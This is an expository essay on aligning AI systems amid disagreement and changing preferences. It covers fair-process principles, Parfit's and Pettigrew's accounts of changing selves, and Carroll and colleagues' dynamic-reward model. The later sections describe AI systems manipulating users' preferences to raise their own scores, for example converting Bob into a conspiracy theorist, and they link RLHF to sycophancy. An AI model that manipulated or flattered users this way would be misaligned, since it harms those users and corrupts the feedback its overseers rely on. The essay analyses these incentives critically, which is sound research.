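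- A *distributionally pluralistic* system gives different answers in roughly the proportions in which people hold them.

The first approach works best for questions. If Leo asks whether eating eggs is wrong, the assistant can explain why Ruth and Daniel disagree, but someone must decide which other views are reasonable enough to include. A summary of the options doesn't help when the assistant has to order one dinner. Steering works well if Ruth and Daniel each have their own assistant and eat separately.

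Matching the distribution could suit a dinner that the three share every night, because each could get their favourite about a third of the time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answers to a controversial question might be fairer than always giving the same one, since any single answer leaves out some relevant considerations. But if a third of the population is wrong about the safe dose of Leo's medicine, a third of the answers shouldn't be wrong too. Anyone using this approach must therefore first decide which questions are matters of value.

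Giving people separate systems doesn't resolve a disagreement when one person's choice harms another. Suppose Ruth has a severe shellfish allergy, and Daniel's assistant plans a meal of prawns cooked in the pan they share. Daniel gets the meal he wanted, but Ruth ends up in hospital. A rule that lets people adjust their own assistants as long as they don't harm anyone else works only where people agree on what counts as harm. Ruth and Daniel would agree that the rule forbids the prawns, but they might disagree about bacon, because Ruth counts both her distress at the smell and what happens to the pig as harms.

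*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that appealing to a harm principle, or to any other rules for balancing people's claims, raises the questions of what the rules should be and who should set them. A system that adapts to each user therefore still needs some rules that no user can change.

Conitzer and colleagues mention other cases where splitting up fails. A national government may need a single system for all its citizens. Separate AI systems may also have to deal with each other, and their goals can conflict. For example, Ruth's assistant might cancel the bacon that Daniel's has just ordered. Splitting up also has a drawback for the household, which wanted to eat together.

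### Three routes to shared principles

Gabriel looks for the shared rules in political philosophy, whose scholars have long asked how people who disagree about the good life can live under the same institutions. He borrows John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people agree on principles for a limited subject, but for different reasons. Ruth might support a rule against wasting food because she cares about animals, while Daniel supports it because he cares about money. They don't need to agree about anything deeper. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles for AI.

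One response to disagreement is to look for principles that people already share. A system could follow the principles of justice that its own society endorses. In the United States, for example, critics have used notions of fairness basic to the criminal justice system to judge algorithms that make parole recommendations. But societies differ, some widely supported practices are oppressive, and AI may be too global a technology to build separately for each country. Gabriel therefore turns to human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

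Human rights would settle some of an assistant's decisions. An assistant that let Leo go hungry to save money would violate his right to food, whatever its score. But human rights don't determine whether his dinner should contain eggs. According to Gabriel, rights against harm have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Human rights doctrine also mainly concerns what states owe individuals, so someone has to work out what it requires of an AI system.

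The 84 codes of AI ethics that Jobin and colleagues reviewed are limited evidence of a consensus, because private companies wrote more of them than any other group did, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel thinks that talk of a consensus may be premature. He adds that people should still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice, which a survey of codes can't show on its own.

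The second route is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, where nobody knows their own place in society or their moral beliefs, so no one can favour principles that suit themselves. Gabriel thinks that people in this position would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A demanding version of this last principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. The choice of principles would also depend on the kind of AI, because a personal assistant needs different ones from a system that runs public services.

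If Ruth, Daniel and Leo didn't know which of them they would turn out to be, they might well reject a nightly majority vote, because one person could lose every time. Taking turns would be safer. This veil of ignorance is less helpful with Ruth's deepest objection. It hides from her whether she believes that hens matter morally, but someone has to settle whether they do before choosing a rule that affects them. A rule that people would accept under imaginary conditions is also different from one they have accepted.

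The third route, social choice, can gain people's actual acceptance of the principles. Gabriel distinguishes two versions. One continuously combines people's preferences as the system makes decisions. He thinks this faces formidable obstacles, including the impossibility theorems and people's inconsistent preferences. In the other, people discuss and vote on the principles themselves. He cites a proposal by Prasad to let a system work out rules for minor goals but require stronger public endorsement for the "constitution" that sets its fundamental ones. A vote can make principles legitimate as well as justified, which matters most when a system makes decisions on a national or international scale.

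Gabriel accepts that voting on principles raises again the questions of who votes and how to count the votes. Following Amartya Sen, he doubts that a perfect method will ever exist, and suggests using public debate to compare the imperfect ones. He also thinks people could combine the three routes. In the household, certain rights could limit what the assistant does to anyone. Each of the three members could then ask whether they would accept a rule for sharing dinners in any of the others' places, before they all vote on it.

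### The argument from fair treatment

Gabriel later developed this idea with Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which argues that AI systems should align with principles that come from fair processes.

1. Other popular targets are incomplete. Neither following human intentions nor being "helpful, honest and harmless" gives enough guidance to systems that work in many domains and affect many parties.
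2. Those targets also have the wrong kind of justification, because they don't take seriously the need to justify what AI systems do.
3. Principles that come from fair processes meet the required standard of public justification, and they give fuller guidance that takes account of context.

The first premise is convincing about the existing targets. Telling the meal assistant to be helpful doesn't tell it whether to help Ruth or Daniel. But principles that come from a fair process can also be incomplete. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. He cites findings that the principles conflict or don't favour either response in a substantial portion of the preference data used to train models. The household might agree unanimously that dinner should be "healthy and affordable", and still have to decide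 what to do when salmon is on sale at twice the price of sausages.

In practice, the people who label training data often make these decisions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares them to judges, who also have to apply conflicting abstract principles. For example, one annotator might prioritise reducing a patient's anxiety and another a different principle, so they would prefer different responses. The paper proposes ways to measure this discretion and applies them to two datasets. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which a published set of principles creates a false impression that a system is ethical, although annotators' unexamined choices have shaped its behaviour.

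Razeghi adds that many such choices only become visible in a model's responses once people are using it, so an audit based on a fixed collection of other text can miss them. A fair process would therefore have to cover how people interpret the principles as well as how they write them. This doesn't refute the first premise, which only compares targets, because principles can leave gaps and still give more guidance than "be helpful".

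The second premise seems right for some systems and excessive for others. In an earlier article, Gabriel argued that in certain contexts AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. If a government uses a system to decide who gets food aid, it owes the applicants a justification that they could accept. A meal planner for three people who can switch it off probably needs only their agreement. General-purpose chatbots are harder to place because people choose to use them, but the chatbots also affect many people who don't use them.

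The third premise is the most open to dispute, because people disagree about fairness too. Großmann considers the proposal more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it shifts the problem to defining a fair process. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* shows how substantial that problem is. Drawing on the philosopher John Broome, it argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. Suppose Leo's illness makes his claim on tonight's dinner twice as strong as Ruth's or Daniel's. Giving each person one vote would ignore this difference. If the assistant always followed the strongest claim, Leo would choose every night, even though Ruth's and Daniel's claims together are as strong as his. A lottery could give Leo a 50% chance of choosing and the others 25% each. But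 somebody would have to judge how strong the claims are, and Ruth may not accept that an illness outweighs a moral objection.

One reasonable reply is that people who want different outcomes often accept the same procedure, such as tossing a coin, and that a procedure doesn't have to be perfect to be better than one party imposing its will. Gabriel and Keeling also need to claim only that we can find procedures that most people accept and that treat nobody's claims as worthless, not that everyone will agree about fairness. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it no longer guarantees that the principles can be justified to everyone.

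A fair procedure can also produce an unfair result. If the household votes every night and Daniel and Leo always outvote Ruth, she has an equal say but never gets a dinner she can eat. Gabriel's list of what a good process needs includes some way of coping with widespread moral error, which suggests that he would leave the outcome of a fair vote open to criticism. But any limits placed on the vote in advance, such as a right to a meal that one's conscience allows, need their own justification.

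### Unequal power within a fair procedure

LaCroix accepts that agreeing on a procedure can reduce conflict over who has authority, but says it can't solve the whole alignment problem. The developer may still give the system a poor proxy for the agreed principles, and people may still be unable to check what the system does. He also doubts that real institutions can make a procedure fully legitimate, because some participants will always have more power, expertise and information than others.

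The point about proxies isn't an objection to Gabriel and Keeling's choice of target. If the household agrees on a fair rota and the assistant misreads the calendar, that is a specification error, and the rota is still the right target. Unequal power is more serious because it affects whether the procedure was fair. Suppose the three of them vote on how the assistant should share out dinners, but Daniel set up the assistant, wrote the options and is the only one who can read its order history. He has most of the influence even though each of them has one vote.

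LaCroix would keep fair procedures but add institutions such as audits, and he wants the people affected by a system to have the power to challenge it. A defender of fair procedures could accept all of this, since Ruth's vote is worth more if she can see the order history too. But these institutions would be hard to set up in practice, because the people with the most influence have the least reason to create them.

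AI developers have also tried to involve the public in choosing their models' values. Anthropic trained earlier models on a written "constitution", which its researchers said they had assembled in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues describe later work by Anthropic and OpenAI as more principled. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the principles came from a vote by members of the public. This partly answers the complaint that a company alone chooses the values, but it gives the public authority only if the company has to act on the result. Whoever chooses the participants and writes the questions also influences the result.

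The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 also divide authority by ranking the parties. Broadly, the company sets the outer limits on how a model behaves. An operator (a business that builds a product on the model) can adjust the model's behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. If a supermarket ran the household's meal assistant on such a model, it could restrict the assistant to its own products, and Ruth could ask for vegan recipes from that range.

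A ranking like this settles many conflicts quickly, and it gives a business some assurance that users can't override its product's basic rules. It doesn't help when Ruth and Daniel are both users and give the assistant opposite instructions for the same dinner. A higher rank also doesn't show that a party has a stronger claim. Leo is the one who has to eat the dinner, but the supermarket outranks him because it built the product.

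## Preference change: what people want does not stay fixed

Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Leo agree in January to take turns choosing dinner. Leo chooses stew for all of his nights, and the assistant records this correctly. By June, Leo would rather have noodles. The rota is as fair as it was, but the record no longer matches what he wants.

Preference change can happen to one person or to a whole population. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that such changes can be gradual or abrupt, lasting or short-lived, and can come from outside a person, from within, or from nothing in particular.

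When we say that Leo's wants have changed, we treat a preference as a state of mind that choices express imperfectly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. Under that definition, it would be hard even to ask whether Leo had changed what he wants or only what he orders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson.

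### What else can change a choice

One evening Leo means to order stew but taps the picture of the noodles. This mistake is noise. If the assistant asked him every day for a month, it would be one wrong answer among many requests for stew.

Another week, Leo hears that the shop has started making its stew with mutton, which he can't stand, so he orders noodles. His choice has changed because his beliefs have, but he still wants the same things from a dinner. If the rumour is false, he will go back to stew as soon as he finds out.

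Temporary states such as hunger also affect choices. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which hunger changed how impatient people were and how they judged risks. If Ruth places her weekly grocery order before she has eaten, she may add three pies that seem absurd to her after dinner.

People with present bias give extra weight to whatever they can have immediately. Suppose Daniel can have a small dessert on Friday, worth 6 to him, or a better one on Saturday, worth 10, and that he halves the value of anything he can't have today. On Monday he compares 3 with 5 and decides to wait. On Friday he compares 6 with 5 and eats the small dessert. He applied the same rule on both days, and next Monday he will plan to wait again. This is a simple case of quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

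*Constructive Alignment* counts both hunger and present bias as ways in which preferences change. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it is useful in practice to separate them from what happened to Leo. Ruth's and Daniel's earlier preferences come back by themselves, so the assistant can often help by waiting an hour or asking in advance. Leo's preferences from January won't come back with waiting. The distinction is less clear when a state like hunger lasts. The same review cites evidence that scarcity pushes people towards urgent needs and away from long-term ones, and if someone has been short of food for ten years, it is hard to say which of their preferences are temporary.

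It can also be hard to tell new information from a change in wants, because people learn about themselves. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that discovering what we find pleasant can change what we value for its own sake. Perhaps Leo would always have loved good noodles but had never tried them. Or perhaps he would have disliked them in January and acquired the taste by eating them every week. His orders would look the same in both cases. If he was learning, his later preference is better informed, and the assistant has a reason to follow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with genuine value change, where the new preference is no better informed or more rational than the old one.

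### A person's change and a population's

A society's preferences can change without anyone changing their mind. For example, a town might have 50 older residents, 40 of whom want meat every day, and 50 younger residents, 10 of whom do, so half the town wants it. If everyone keeps the preferences they had as young adults, that share will fall to 20% once the older residents have died and another 50 people with the younger group's tastes have grown up.

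According to *Constructive Alignment*, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people's early experiences shape their core values and that a society's values shift as new generations replace old ones. Large surveys across many countries have found that values differ between generations and that these differences are linked to economic security and stable institutions.

Conversely, individuals' preferences can change while the population's overall preferences stay the same. Adolescents tend to care a great deal about novelty and the approval of their peers, and older people increasingly prioritise emotional stability and close relationships. If every generation develops this way and the mix of ages stays constant, surveys of the whole population will give the same result each time. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell the two patterns apart.

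The two patterns also raise different moral questions. Leo has had both tastes, and he can regret the change or be glad of it. When one generation replaces another, the old and new preferences belong to different people. Deciding which should count is then more like settling a value disagreement, except that some of the people on one side are dead or not yet born.

### What Leo will want, and which Leo to serve

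An assistant that plans months ahead for Leo may be uncertain about what he will want later and about which of his preferences should count when the earlier and later ones conflict.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates preference change with a woman called Alice. Because of health problems, she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. Both requests are clear, but the assistant still has to decide which one to follow.

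Better prediction helps only with the first uncertainty. Suppose that in January the assistant could foresee Leo's tastes perfectly. If it suggests noodles every week, he will love noodles by June and have no interest in stew. If it keeps to stew, he will love stew as much as ever. The assistant then knows what Leo will want under each plan, but not which plan is better for him. It also can't avoid the choice by saying it didn't know its suggestions would change him.

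Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no way of acting is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. They note that adding the person's changing state of mind to the model doesn't resolve this, and that people's judgement of such a case can depend on details the mathematics leaves out. For example, an assistant might draw Leo into something he dislikes at first and is later glad to be doing. Most people would react differently if it were online gambling than if it were physiotherapy, even if his ratings at every stage were identical.

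For some changes, the first uncertainty may be impossible to remove. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise, and some also change what they value. Becoming a parent can do both. A childless person deciding whether to have a child may therefore be unable to judge how good parenthood would be for them, because they can't yet imagine being the person they would become. Paul suggests that they could instead ask whether they want to discover what that life is like.

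Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He has watched friends become parents, and some of them came to value time with their children above time with their friends. This gives him some evidence about what might happen to him, even if Paul is right that he can't imagine it from the inside. But even if he were certain how he would change, he would still face his main difficulty, which is whether to choose by his present values or by those he would have as a father.

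### The nobleman's promise

One answer is to side with the earlier self. The best case for it is a story in Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later his ideals do fade, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

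Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, but there are exceptions. If someone asks a friend never to give him cigarettes and later pleads for one, the friend needn't give in, because addiction impairs the smoker's judgement. Parfit rules out this explanation for the nobleman, who is sober, well informed and in his right mind. If his wife is still bound, it can only be because she made the promise, in some sense, to somebody else.

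Parfit thinks there is such a sense. He compares a person to a nation, which survives as long as its people, its political system and the like continue. These continuities vary in strength, and historians sometimes find it more accurate to speak of a new nation. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival also consists in links, such as memory, character and intention, that can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, we may speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife can then see herself as bound to the young man she married, and her middle-aged husband as someone who has no power to release her.

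Parfit says that she might well regard herself as bound, and that the Complex View makes such claims more plausible without entailing them. He also expects cases like this to be rare. Pettigrew reads him more strongly, as inviting us to agree that she should refuse.

The story probably owes some of its force to the young man's generosity. Suppose instead that he is greedy at 25, fears that he will grow kinder, and makes his wife promise to stop him from giving anything away. At 50 he asks her to let him feed the peasants. The links between his two selves are just as weak as in the original story, but few people would want her to refuse. This suggests that we side with the generous young man partly because we favor socialism, or at least charity, and only partly because he is the earlier self.

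The story gives little support for holding Leo to stew. His taste in dinners was never an ideal he organised his life around, and he has kept his memories, character and family. If he had made Ruth promise in January never to let him have noodles, she would do nothing wrong by letting him have them in June. Alice's case is harder, because her request for fast food may come from a passing craving, like the smoker's, or from a considered decision that she would rather enjoy her food than live longer.

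### Wants that shrink to fit

People sometimes stop wanting a thing because they can't have it. The political theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation, and in *Sour Grapes* (1983) compared it to Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox, who doesn't notice his change of mind, from a person who deliberately trains himself to want what he can have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the idea from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, and are especially concerned with preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

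Leo may be a mild case. The shop delivers noodles quickly but is often out of stewing beef, and he may have given up on stew after a few disappointments. If so, his contentment in June is poor evidence that he has lost nothing, because he would be just as content if he had lost something and adjusted to it.

Adapting to circumstances does not by itself discredit a preference. Leo loves stew because that was what his mother could afford to cook. If adaptation discredited his taste for noodles, it would also discredit his taste for stew, and the assistant would have no preference to serve. It is more promising to ask how someone came to adapt. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who values only serious things and wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Giang expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance right, will gradually make him more like her. His surroundings will change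 him, as the shop changed Leo, but he foresees the change and wants it.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's own proposal gives weight to a person's past, present and future selves. He compares the person to a company, with these selves as its members and the present self as the chief executive who decides for them all. On his view, the present self should rate each option by a weighted average of how good the different selves would find the result.

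His main example is Aneri, who has to choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. If she joins the police, her values will probably adjust to the job, and she will come to value being a police officer at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are. Suppose that she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of $\alpha$ and her future self the remaining $1-\alpha$. Conservation scores 5 whatever the weights, and the police score

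$$3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha) = 10 - 7\alpha.$$

This is more than 5 whenever $\alpha$ is less than $5/7$, or about 0.71.

| Weight on present self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 5 | Police, narrowly |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 5 | Conservation |

Aneri's decision therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality alone places few limits on them. But he suggests that she might give less weight to a future self who shares few of her memories or values, and some weight to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from.

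Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's account gives people little practical guidance. She discusses his example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. Fernando wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, and can justify this by giving more weight to the present self and the values closest to it. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that Fernanda's later self has morally better values and should get more weight for that reason.

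Burri acknowledges that Pettigrew could add moral quality to the list of considerations. But if the theory can accommodate any sensible reason for changing the weights, then those reasons mostly determine the result, and the weighted average only records it. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

Comparing the selves' numbers is also difficult, as it was with Ruth's and Daniel's points. One simple method gives each self's worst possible outcome a 0 and its best a 1. Pettigrew rejects it with the example of a man who keeps imagining worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 on his scale and raises the scores of other outcomes, so the method implies that he values lemon ice cream more each time he imagines a worse torture.

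Elster's fox is also a problem for the proposal, because it is often easier to change what people want than to give them what they want. If the satisfaction of future selves counts, someone who lives under an oppressive government might do better by learning not to mind it than by resisting. Pettigrew responds by giving less weight to selves whose values are far from those of the present self. He argues that a later Fernando who craved the portraits more intensely would also be further from Fernando's present values, so the reduced weight would balance the stronger craving.

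The strength of a later wish and the weight it is given balance only if the weight falls fast enough as the strength grows. If each doubling of strength halves the weight, the wish's influence stays the same. If each doubling cuts the weight by only a third, the influence grows by a third each time, and an extreme enough craving eventually outweighs competing wishes. The theory does not require the weight to fall by as much as half.

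Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different worry, that dividing people into selves can overlook the practical unity that makes someone a person and not just a series of moments. Leo has one life to lead and doesn't experience June as the month when somebody else takes over. Part of what he has to decide is how his old and new tastes fit into that life.

### Preferences that form in the choosing

All these proposals assume that people have definite preferences at each time. Psychologists have found that this is often only partly true. *Constructive Alignment* describes experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients would survive than when they heard how many would die, although the odds were the same. What people seem to prefer can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put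 a price on them, and on the order of the questions.

Making a choice can also change what people prefer later. Early experiments found that after people chose between two options, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. One explanation was that people adjust their opinions to feel consistent with what they have done. Later studies suggest that the effect occurs mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, and that people partly learn what they like by choosing. Neuroimaging studies have found that difficult choices can leave lasting changes in how the brain represents the options' value.

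Such experiments are easy to misread because a choice reveals a preference and may also change it. Suppose Leo hastily rates stew and noodles at 6 each, but really likes noodles a little more. Given a choice, he picks noodles. When he rates them again, more carefully, he gives noodles 7 and stew 5. He preferred noodles all along, but the new ratings make it look as if choosing them made him like them more. To rule this out, researchers can have a comparison group rate the foods twice before choosing. If the ratings move apart just as much in that group, the choice can't be the cause.

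Some preferences are more stable than these results might suggest. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. People often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, and abstract values persist for a long time across many situations. The evidence that people construct their preferences is strongest for choices between options they have no settled view about. Leo may have had no real preference between two brands of noodles until the assistant asked him, but he is much more likely to have already had one about whether to eat with his family.

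If a preference didn't exist until someone asked about it, a different answer later doesn't necessarily mean that anything changed. In that case, the assistant also can't avoid influencing Leo just by asking him what he wants, because the wording of the question, the options listed and their order may all affect what he comes to prefer.

### Opinions, behaviour and values

An AI system may change a person's opinions, habits or values, and it can change one without changing the others. Suppose the assistant tells Daniel how much land it takes to produce beef. He may believe it and go on eating steak, in which case only his opinion has changed. He may eat less steak because the assistant has moved it to the bottom of the menu, which changes his behaviour and perhaps nothing else. The only clear change in his values would be a third case, in which he comes to care about land use in a way he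 didn't before and brings it up when he is choosing a car.

*Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which researchers placed simple autonomous agents in a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation only between particular pairs, but cooperation rose across the whole group. This is evidence that even basic systems can change what people do by affecting how they interact, without having to persuade them. The experiment doesn't show that anyone came to value cooperation more. The participants may have wanted the same things throughout and found that cooperating had become a better way to get them.

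The same paper gives more dramatic examples, such as video recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, and people who come to rely emotionally on AI therapists or AI romantic partners. Those would be deeper changes than a rise in cooperation, but their cause is hard to isolate in everyday life. A person who is becoming a fan anyway will watch more videos, and the system will recommend more in response. To find out how much the recommendations contributed, researchers would have to assign them at random and compare the resulting groups.

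Randomisation alone wouldn't show that people's values had changed. A natural way to test whether a chatbot is persuasive is to ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. A shift in their answers shows a changed opinion, but if the chatbot supplied new facts, the shift may only be a response to those facts, like Leo's reaction to the rumour about the mutton. Giving people a real choice that requires them to give something up tests their behaviour. To show that their values had changed, a study would also need to check that they apply the new priority in situations the chatbot never mentioned, and still do so long after the conversations end.

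When measuring preference change, how long an effect lasts can matter more than how large it is at first. A shift of ten points on a hundred-point scale that disappears within a week is more like Ruth's hunger than Leo's change of taste. But suppose each week's suggestions moved Leo only two points towards noodles, and half of each shift lasted. If the lasting parts simply added up, which they might not, they would total 26 points after six months. An experiment with a single conversation could detect the first week's shift, which contributes one of those points, but it would not measure the other 25.

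Even if we had clear evidence that the assistant had changed Leo's tastes, we would still have to decide whether it had wronged him. A similar question arises about nudges, which steer a choice by changing how the options appear without removing any of them. One test of a nudge is whether people judge afterwards that it was good for them. Pettigrew discusses a 2019 objection to this test from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

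Pettigrew's book gives another reason to distrust such approval. He imagines choosing between two novels, knowing that whichever one he reads will absorb him so much that he will be glad he picked it. Since he would be glad either way, his future gladness gives him no reason to pick one over the other. Leo is likewise glad of his noodles in June, but he would have been glad of stew if the assistant had kept to that.

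## Responses to preference change: which preferences should a system serve?

Leo's assistant has to order dinner every day, even if no one has settled which of his changing preferences it should serve. Parfit and Pettigrew wrote about people who make such choices for themselves or hold each other to promises. An AI system adds a difficulty because it can change the preferences that determine its score.

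### A model in which the person changes

Researchers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon, and the reward function stays the same throughout.

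Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, $s$, such as what is in Leo's fridge;
- a set of *cognitive states*, $\theta$, which cover anything about the person that affects how they judge an outcome;
- a set of actions, $a$, such as suggesting noodles;
- a transition rule, $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person;
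- a reward function, $R_\theta$, for every cognitive state.

Under this transition rule, an order of noodles can change both what is in the fridge and Leo's cognitive state. The separate reward functions let us ask how Leo in January would evaluate a dinner he will eat in June. Cognitive states include more than preferences, because methods that learn rewards from people's feedback can't reliably separate what someone wants from what they believe or how they feel. Leo's reaction to the rumour about mutton could therefore also count as a change of reward function.

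A policy is optimal by $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by every $\theta$ the person could reach.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original view. His two views score the actions like this:

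| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's altered view | 100 | −100 |

A system that serves his original preferences should never show him the material, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, while one that serves his altered preferences should always show it. No policy is optimal under both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

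Suppose the developer scores each step by the view Bob holds at that moment, which seems to respect him as he is. Doing nothing for $H$ steps scores $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores $-100$ at the first step, while he still objects, and $100$ at each later step, for a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
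| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. This is an influence incentive, which Carroll and colleagues define as an objective whose optimal policies all change how a person's cognitive states develop, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

One might reply that the −100 penalty is too small. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, a longer conversion should get a larger penalty under his original view. But then the scores under his altered view could be raised in response, and the adjustments would never end.

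Adding up scores from different views can even lead a system to choose an option that scores lower under every view. In another of their examples, being left alone scores 5 and being influenced scores 0 under a person's first view, and the scores are 25 and 20 under the second. Being left alone is better by 5 points under both. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system changes the person only because the scores are higher under the second view.

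### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Four of them maximise the expected value of the same sum,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and differ only in which $\theta$ does the scoring. The *real-time* objective uses $\theta_t$, the person's view at each step. The *final* objective uses $\theta_H$, the view they end up with, and the *initial* objective uses $\theta_0$, the view they started with. The *privileged* objective uses one view, $\theta^*$, that the developer has picked as correct. The *myopic* objective uses the current view but counts only the current step.

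Two others refer to $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, the policy of doing nothing. The *natural-shift* objective scores each step by the views the person would have held at that time without the system, weighted by their probabilities, so it replaces $R_\theta$ in the sum with

$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The *constrained* objective uses real-time scores but allows only policies under which the person's views develop exactly as they would have without the system. The eighth objective, *ParetoUD*, sets a minimum standard for every view instead of choosing among them.

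| Objective | What it does with Bob, who starts with his original view | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards moving people to views that give higher scores |
| Final | Converts him, even with a single step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Entrenches the first view, and can still cause influence |
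| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for helping people improve on the course they would have taken, and can still cause influence |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Can reward influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Depends on the view chosen | Somebody has to choose the correct view |
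| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except doing nothing |

Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use, although the comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. A recommender system that learns from clicks is close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF for chatbots resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

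The table makes the cautious objectives look better than they are, because most people think Bob should be left alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would side with the later Diana, though they sided with the earlier Bob, much as they would judge physiotherapy and gambling differently. That judgement about Diana is open to dispute, since pestering a tired adult may be paternalistic. But no rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently, so a developer who wants to distinguish them needs a fact from outside the model, such as that conspiracy theories are false.

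### Keeping the first view

The real-time objective rewards the system for changing the preferences it is scored by, so an obvious remedy is to score it by the user's initial preferences throughout. A developer could learn Leo's preferences in January and have the assistant maximise their satisfaction from then on. If he later came to love noodles, the assistant would still be scored by his January preferences.

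The initial objective leads to lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. Under the initial objective, the system should then show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he came to doubt them by chance, the system would try to convert him back, because its actions would still be scored by his initial preferences. In a more ordinary example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

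Retraining the chatbot every month doesn't necessarily help. If the chatbot has kept the user's preferences from changing, he will express the same ones each time, and the new data will appear to confirm the old data.

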